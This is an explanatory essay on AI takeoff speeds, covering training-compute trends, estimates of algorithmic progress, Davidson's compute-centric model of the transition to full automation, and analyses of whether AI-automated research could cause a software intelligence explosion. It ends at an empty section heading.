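Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested data up to May 2024 for changes in the growth rate of training compute. The clearest change among the largest models was a slowdown around 2018, possibly because experiments had been small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed big dedicated clusters. Training compute for language models grew much faster than fivefold a year until about 2020, when it caught up with that of the largest AI systems of any kind, and then slowed to the general pace.

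The same thing may now be happening with reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement entirely from what it did afterwards, chiefly more reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning one year and half of it the next, while the total grows fivefold, compute for reinforcement learning grows 250-fold. That jump can't be repeated, because once reinforcement learning takes half the total, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total does.

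If this was the main cause of the acceleration, the pace should eventually fall back. The ECI hadn't shown such a slowdown by November 2026. A single unusually large training run can also look like an acceleration, because it brings forward capabilities that would otherwise have come with a later model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this one of the likelier explanations for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

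### Three, six or sixty times a year

The other input is algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. This includes gains from better training data. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers several hundred models from 2012 to 2023. They use a formula in which a model predicts text better when it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training text. Newer models do better than their size and data would suggest, as if they had more of both, and they measure algorithmic progress by how fast this advantage grows. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training,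 in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which Ho later admitted is false. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote for Epoch AI, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year on updated data.

The sixfold estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses benchmark results instead of text prediction, and so picks up some of the training that comes after pretraining. Its formula is

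C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, so that only compute could explain the differences. They got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could have achieved the same gain by multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

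The weak point is the estimate of k, which rests on three families of four models each. One family gives about four times a year and another gives about twenty. With statistical error included, the full range is from one (no progress) to fifty.

These numbers also give a rough idea of what it would take to produce the acceleration. Before April 2024, capability rose by 0.352 units a year, which at k = 0.168 is equivalent to an eightfold annual increase in compute. Actual compute grew fivefold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.6 for better methods. Afterwards, capability rose by 0.689 units a year, equivalent to a 60-fold annual increase in compute. If actual compute still grew fivefold a year, better methods must have contributed a factor of 12.

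The step in September 2024 is easier to explain. Ho reports that on benchmarks of science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models did about as well as conventional models with ten times the training compute. If progress had been worth a factor of eight a year, a tenfold gain is about 13 months of progress, close to the ten months that o1-mini's score suggests. Sustaining a twelvefold gain in methods every year would be much harder. Alternatively, k itself may have changed, so that each increase in compute now adds more capability than before.

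The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to train a model that reached each of several scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The rates for individual scores range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two or three models. MIRI's forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and 200-fold.

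One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by making almost any later model look efficient in comparison. The author reran the analysis without them and got results of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they do more computation for each answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast for one score implied a 13-fold fall in a year.

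The 16- to 60-fold estimate measures how quickly companies with less compute catch up to an existing capability. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The speed of a transition depends more on how fast new methods improve the best models, and the threefold and sixfold estimates are better guides to that.

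Ho's personal best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that methods become about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty times. Ho finds even the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look very different.

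Better data could explain part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that careful filtering of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

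Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives a combined gain of about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured the two together and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Both totals are far less than a million-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The rest of the gap may come from the growth of compute itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested made a modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it.

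The modern design, the Transformer, was introduced in 2017 and lets each word draw directly on all the words before it. Its advantage grew with scale, rising from 7.9 to 29 times when the researchers set a stricter target for prediction error, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the two curves to the amounts of training compute used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

At 2023 budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text, was worth another 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. These multiply to roughly 3,400. The first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth much more at large scale than at small. Better data and other changes they didn't test might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this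 total and 22,000.

This undermines the idea of effective compute, which multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency as if each could change without affecting the other. Suppose a new algorithm running on 10¹⁸ operations does as well as the old one on 10¹⁹, a tenfold gain, and that the gain grows with scale. On 10²¹ operations the new algorithm matches the old one on 10²³, and on 10²⁴ it matches the old one on 10²⁷. A developer who measures the tenfold gain at the smallest scale and then buys a million times more compute would expect effective compute to rise by a factor of 10 × 10⁶, or ten million, but it would rise by a factor of a billion.

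Someone looking back on this history would credit algorithms with a thousandfold gain, even though there was only one new idea. The new algorithm's measured advantage would have stayed tenfold if the developer had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, that advantage grows by 60% a year for as long as the scaling continues.

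The measured rate therefore depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress over ordinary Transformers is zero. Researchers had run into a milder form of this problem with image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a demanding performance target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the improvement, because older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it.

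*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea, a model in which better algorithms improve capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If automated researchers deliver a hundredfold improvement but the developer has only enough compute to benefit from a twofold one, capability doubles and then stays there until more chips arrive, whereas the usual formula would predict the full hundredfold gain at once. The paper treats it as settled that past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales.

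The experiments don't justify that much confidence. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the totals a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and they only covered methods up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Ho also points out that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that, but better data might. A chip shortage would slow both algorithmic progress and compute growth if progress comes mainly from scale, but if it comes mainly from data, developers could keep improving their models for some time with the chips they already have.

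## Davidson's model of the gap between partial and full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made the first detailed attempt to turn the growth of effective compute into a length for the transition. At its core is a simple ratio:

length of transition = gap ÷ speed.

The gap runs from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. Davidson measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, and his best guess is four, or 10,000 times as much. The speed of crossing the gap is the number of orders of magnitude that the largest training run gains each year.

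Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, split the speed into three parts. Over the previous decade, growth in spending had added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper computation 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4, for a total of 1.0, or a tenfold gain every year. During the transition, he expects spending to add only 0.3, because budgets and chip supplies are limited. But he expects cheaper computation to add 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8, because AI will be helping with research. That would total 1.3, or a twentyfold gain every year.

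At that speed, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about three years to cross, a gap of two takes a year and a half, and a gap of eight takes six years. The slides also give extreme cases with different speeds. A gap of one order of magnitude takes six months at two orders of magnitude per year, and a gap of eight takes 16 years at 0.5 per year.

The speed isn't constant, though, which makes the size of the gap matter more. Davidson estimates that if AI gave researchers no help, better chips, better algorithms and growing chip production would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A developer could also gain one further order of magnitude, but only once, by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, this one-time gain would cover up to half, and the crossing would take two or three years. With a gap of four, the other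 sources would have to supply three, which would take about eight years. With a gap of eight, the one-time gain would cover only an eighth, and the crossing would take more than 17 years.

### Estimating the gap

Davidson based his estimate of the training computation needed for full automation on researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation would train human-level AI. His median, adapted from hers, is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the gap could be at most 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Open Philanthropy's published summary gives 7.5, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) Davidson also judged that a run 300 times larger than that would still fall short of the 20% mark, which lowers the limit to about nine.

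The full *Takeoff speeds report* looks for evidence of where in that range the gap falls. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson roughly estimated that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The board game Go suggests a smaller gap. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points. Four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude, would therefore cover the difference.

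Evidence from brain size also suggests a small gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with perhaps 4.5 more IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times larger and, if the pattern held that far, would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson called this extrapolation heroic. It also treats ability as a single quantity, even though calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers that people with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their heads.

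The practical difficulty of automating part of a job narrows the gap too. Suppose the economy contains 100 small tasks and every job uses 90 of them. If reorganising a job around AI is worthwhile only once AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, companies will automate very little until AI can do almost everything. But the gap may be wider if some skills take far more compute to learn because success or failure shows up only after a long time. Feedback that takes a month instead of ten seconds could widen the gap by more than five orders of magnitude.

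Davidson estimated the gap at four orders of magnitude, and said that one or eight wouldn't surprise him. The estimate also depends on how hard AGI is to build. He put the gap at two or three orders of magnitude if 10³⁰ operations would be enough, and at five or six if it would take 10³⁸ or more.

### How the simulation works

Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model to let the speed change along the way. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces an online version whose inputs anyone can change.

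At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations and all of them at 10³⁶. The number of chips available to run copies of the AI is rarely a limit.

AI then takes over those tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. If it does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output rises further because AI can do much more work on its tasks than people did. But the tasks that still need people limit total output, and with Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output by a factor of more than 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of research tasks therefore makes research 1.25 to 2 times as productive,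 automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as productive, and automating three-quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as productive.

Some tasks need equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour working with today's equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computers that run experiments serve as the equipment.

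In Davidson's model, investment grows faster after "wake up", the point at which governments and investors grasp what AI is worth. In the simulation, this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The world's chip production doubles about every three years. Davidson based this figure on the recent growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War.

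More research brings better chips and algorithms, with diminishing returns. Fitting past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles computation per dollar about five times. Doubling cumulative spending on software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms only about 1.25 times. Hardware still responds slowly to a rise in annual spending, because the cumulative total is already large. If annual spending on hardware research starts growing by 17% a year instead of 5%, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to reach even 10% a year. The simulation then begins its next step with better technology and a richer economy, so the training run is larger and AI can do more tasks.

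With Davidson's best guesses, the transition takes about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research and about five if it does. A short calculation gives almost the same speed-up. Let u be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that research goes 1/u times as fast as it would without AI and that each further task takes the same amount of research to automate. Going from u = 0.8 to zero would take 0.8 units of time without AI's help, but with it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast. Automating the first half of the remaining tasks takes three-quarters of that time, so the second half goes three times as fast as the first.

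### The range of results

Since nearly all the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges Davidson thought plausible. The table shows the results for runs that reach full automation by 2100, next to Davidson's own estimates, which account for factors the model leaves out.

| Chance that the transition is shorter | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
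|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The median is below the five years of the best-guess run for two reasons. Epoch AI discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. And in some runs AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it can automate 20% of the wider economy.

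Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation, and it doesn't require a jump in capability. In the median results, algorithms double in efficiency every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

The model's results depend most on the compute needed to train AGI. Lowering its median from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations cuts the median transition to 1.7 years. If AGI is easy to build, the gap is smaller, and developers will still be using only a small part of the world's chips when they start to cross it. In 2022 the largest training run used less than a thousandth of the compute Davidson thought one run could realistically use. A company that bought most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year could make its next run a hundred times larger and cross a gap of two orders of magnitude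 almost at once. Many of the simulated transitions that last less than a year happen this way.

The size of the gap comes second, followed by how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles and how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried changing the inputs in the online version of Davidson's model. He could remove the sharp acceleration by assuming that extra researchers add almost nothing or that bottlenecks dominate, but he thought both assumptions fitted poorly with what economists observe. Leaving those two inputs at their normal settings and switching all the others to Davidson's conservative values also removed it, so several mildly pessimistic guesses can have the same effect as one extreme guess.

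### Objections and replies

The model's biggest simplification is that it places every system on a single scale. AI is far better at some tasks than others, and two systems with the same effective compute can have quite different skills. Davidson replies that he allowed for this by choosing a wide gap, since uneven skills let AI do 20% of tasks long before it can do the hardest ones. AGI in his sense can also be a collection of specialised systems. That is a fair answer about the length of the transition, but the model still can't show which tasks will be automated late, and a delay in automating an AI research task would matter much more than a delay in automating an accounting task. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains from algorithms depend on scale raises a separate problem, because the model combines progress in chips and algorithms as if the two were independent.

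The model also leaves out the possibility, which Alexander associates with MIRI, that a new kind of AI would make these compute calculations irrelevant. Davidson found the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing, but he gave about a 6% chance to a jump, somewhere around the human range, worth more than ten years of progress. This is the main reason his own probability of a transition in less than a year is higher than the simulation's.

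The transition could also take longer if it depends on a breakthrough that researchers haven't yet made. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Kannegieter argued that language models lacked common sense and had persistent trouble with logic, mathematics and anything unlike their training data, so progress might stall until researchers found something new. The claim about mathematics now looks much weaker, because AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Progress could still stall elsewhere, since success in mathematics doesn't show that the same methods will work for every other cognitive task.

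A more basic complaint is that the inputs are guesses. Davidson described his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and some of the evidence on the gap is even weaker. For example, he considered whether rats could do a fifth of human cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. Alexander worried that people who build models with this many inputs keep adjusting them until the answer looks sensible, and he noticed that Davidson's median date for full automation, 2043, was close to what others in the field already believed. He was less suspicious of the three-year transition, since there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. The simulation can't improve the guesses, but it does show what follows from them, so someone who expects a 20-year transition can find out which inputs would have to change.

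The history of game-playing AI gives some reason to expect a slower transition. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, but in Davidson's model it crosses the human range in most valuable work within a few years. Davidson suggests this may be because the game programs had little funding and no help from AI, and because skill varies much less among professionals than it does when beginners are included.

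Delays could also lengthen the transition. The simulation assumes that companies use each new AI as soon as it exists and that the workers it replaces move immediately to tasks that still need people. In a reply to readers, Davidson agreed that slower moves between jobs would lengthen the transition, but expected this to matter mostly outside AI research. He thought AI might replace every truck driver but would probably take over only parts of each researcher's job. AI companies also face fewer rules and no wary customers when they use AI on their own research. He expected delays and other work the simulation leaves out, such as collecting training data, to make the transition about 30% longer in total.

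The model doesn't represent firms' incentives, which Davidson called a significant weakness. Investment grows at rates he chose, whether or not the next training run would pay for itself.

### Inputs that later evidence has overtaken

Several of Davidson's inputs now look too conservative. His median scenario put "wake up" around 2034, which Alexander already considered far too late in June 2023, although he doubted that a single date made sense. Davidson also expected the largest training run to cost about $4 billion in 2030, about 400 times the estimated cost of Google's PaLM model in 2022. Epoch AI has since found that spending grows about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 400-fold increase would arrive in 2027.

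The assumption about algorithms is now the most outdated. The simulation assumed that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 2.5 years in the past, a gain of about 32% a year. Davidson chose this deliberately conservative figure although most measurements in particular fields already showed faster progress. Even the low estimates published since then are around threefold a year. He said that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten the transition.

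Developers have also learned to get better results from a model by letting it think for longer. Davidson allowed for this, and guessed that it could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. The roughly tenfold saving from the first reasoning models is at the low end of his range.

These changes don't all shorten the transition. If faster spending has already pushed the share of the world's chips used in one training run much of the way to its limit, developers have less room to raise it while crossing the gap. It has also become hard to tell where AI now stands on Davidson's scale. If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since 2022, it reached about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 10³⁰ operations in Davidson's units, nearly two orders of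 magnitude short of his 20% mark. If they have improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it is equivalent to about 2 × 10³³, more than an order of magnitude past the mark. The transition in Davidson's model may therefore be some way off or already under way, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

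## Whether AI research done by AI can sustain its own acceleration

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this conclusion depends on each new machine designing a better one in turn, a step Good left implicit.

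Even then, progress may not be explosive, because each machine could take longer to design than the last or improve on it by less. In Bostrom's terms, Good's argument covers the effort behind each improvement but not the difficulty of finding it.

Recent work is mostly about whether an intelligence explosion could happen through software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, but it has to wait for factories to produce better chips. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses this difference to distinguish fast and slow views of the transition. On the fast view, a software loop takes AI far beyond human ability within months of automating AI research. On the slow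 view, the loop takes years because AI also has to automate the physical work of making its own hardware.

### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the feedback loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, it takes four researchers four and a half months. In this case, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

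Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Economists who study innovation use a more general formula. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the research effort. In suitable units,

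growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the pace of progress for a given research effort.

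While people do the research, R doesn't depend directly on S. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives

growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as S rises, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

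The same formula gives the length of each doubling. When S doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2. Then β is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, ten doublings take T × (1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + … + 0.89⁹), or about 6.3T. The table compares this case with cases where r has other values and λ is still 1.

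| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53T | 1,100T |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14T | 46T |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10T | 20T |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7T | 12T |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3T | 8.3T |

If the first doubling takes a month, a millionfold gain takes about eight months when r is 1.2 and about 91 years when r is 0.7. The difference is much harder to see at the start. The third doubling takes 1.17 months when r is 0.9 and 0.88 months when r is 1.1, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to reliably tell those apart. An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, although Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might keep growth near that threshold by tightening and relaxing restrictions, much as they did during the COVID pandemic.

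Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is about a 30-fold gain in ten months. They very roughly compare this to what AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The gain would also start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

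### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, but r can also describe research done by people. If software has been improving at a steady rate, then R^λ and S^β must have been growing equally fast, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For software, Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate uses the median improvement on large problems across many families of algorithms, which was about 28% a year. For research effort, it uses programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, which grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing the two gives an r of four.

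They put more weight on Epoch AI's analyses of particular fields, which measure effort by the number of researchers. For computer vision, Epoch AI's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Early internal work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for computer vision.

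Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, which leave out much of what developers do after the main training run, as well as methods that make a model think faster. Including these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new capabilities as well as efficiency might double it again. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when compute was growing quickly, and researchers may have depended on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

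That range allows almost any outcome. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, the first ten doublings take a little over three months when r is 2 and about 85 years when r is 0.5. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely if nobody acts to slow it down, but aren't confident either way.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues reached the firmer conclusion that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they described the data as limited and the models as stylised. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

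The estimates in Chan and colleagues come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This can make the estimates wrong if ideas also came from neighbouring fields that were growing at a different rate. For example, if the true research effort grew by 30% a year and the number of authors by only 20%, the estimate of r would be 1.5 times its true value.

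### How quickly the loop would speed up

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. Starting from that pace, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

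This calculation depends on λ as well as r. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and for a given r, a higher λ makes it accelerate more sharply. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard growth model that Ord describes keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23 with a λ of 1 and about 44 with a λ of 0.5.

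But the calculation leaves out the jump in research effort when AI first takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. Given the uncertainty, the figure could be anywhere from two million to 200 million.

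The estimate assumes that AI able to match expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would bring down the cost, so the increase in research capacity might be gradual.

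It is also unclear how much such a large workforce would help. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. This can't be right, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and experiments take time to run. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have tested these formulas only on growth of a few per cent a year. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate a much smaller speedup, in which full automation might shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two months.

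A three- to sixfold speed-up from a thousandfold larger workforce implies a λ of roughly 0.2. If λ were that low and r were at the average of the newer estimates, a further tenfold increase in pace would take about 60 doublings, a billion-billion-fold gain. Software would probably reach its limits long before that. So even with r above 1, progress might jump to a faster pace and then accelerate very little.

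### The time it takes to train a successor

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every round of improvement required such a run, each round would take at least three months, however many AI researchers were working on it.

Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by changing its instructions, its tools or the shorter stages at the end of its training. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut the next run to a third of the length and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. Suppose the first run takes three months and each later run takes 20% less time than the last. Ten runs then take about 13 months instead of 30, and the total stays below 15 months however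 many runs follow.

However, shortening a training run leaves less of the gain for making the model more capable. In the first example, a developer who kept the run at its original length could have used the full 30-fold gain for that purpose. Eth and Davidson accept that it may not be possible to keep shortening training runs and keep r above 1 at the same time.

Ord shows that this delay also changes the mathematics. The formula for S treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But AI improves in steps, and Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current level. Capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It stays finite because in any finite time the system takes a finite number of steps, each adding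 a finite amount, whereas the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity within the time of the first generation.

Progress could reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many generations of AI fit in before it. They would fit if each generation took 20% less time than the one before, but not if the first took three months and the next ones took a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, because the total time would still grow without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that progress would accelerate while AI was shortening the generations, settle into a much faster but steady exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

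Whether the curve has a vertical asymptote affects how to interpret early signs of acceleration, even though researchers who use these formulas don't expect literally infinite intelligence. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual formula would imply that it would become infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that growth rates can keep rising forever without any such date. Finding r above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but it can't establish what happens outside that range. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their loops take.

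The choice of measure matters too. A model that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test could in principle have an infinite time horizon and still be worse than people at learning new things or coming up with original ideas.

None of this makes a fast transition safe. In the stepwise example, capability rises more than three-million-fold in five generations, or 15 months if each generation takes three months. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the old pace.

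### Research tasks that still need people

Everything above assumes that AI can do all of AI research. As in Davidson's model, any tasks that still need people would limit the speed-up. If those tasks made up 5% of the work and nothing could substitute for them, research would stop accelerating as it approached 20 times its old pace.

The limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, so whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly that happens. Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which finds that, in theory, fast enough automation can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks.

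The evidence for this is weak, as they acknowledge. The 2026 paper models automation of hardware research as well as software research, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. It also works out what would happen if automation were fast enough, not whether it will be. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow down the rest. Chan and colleagues do give reasons to expect AI research to be automated earlier than most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have detailed records of how they do it.

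### Whether r would stay above 1

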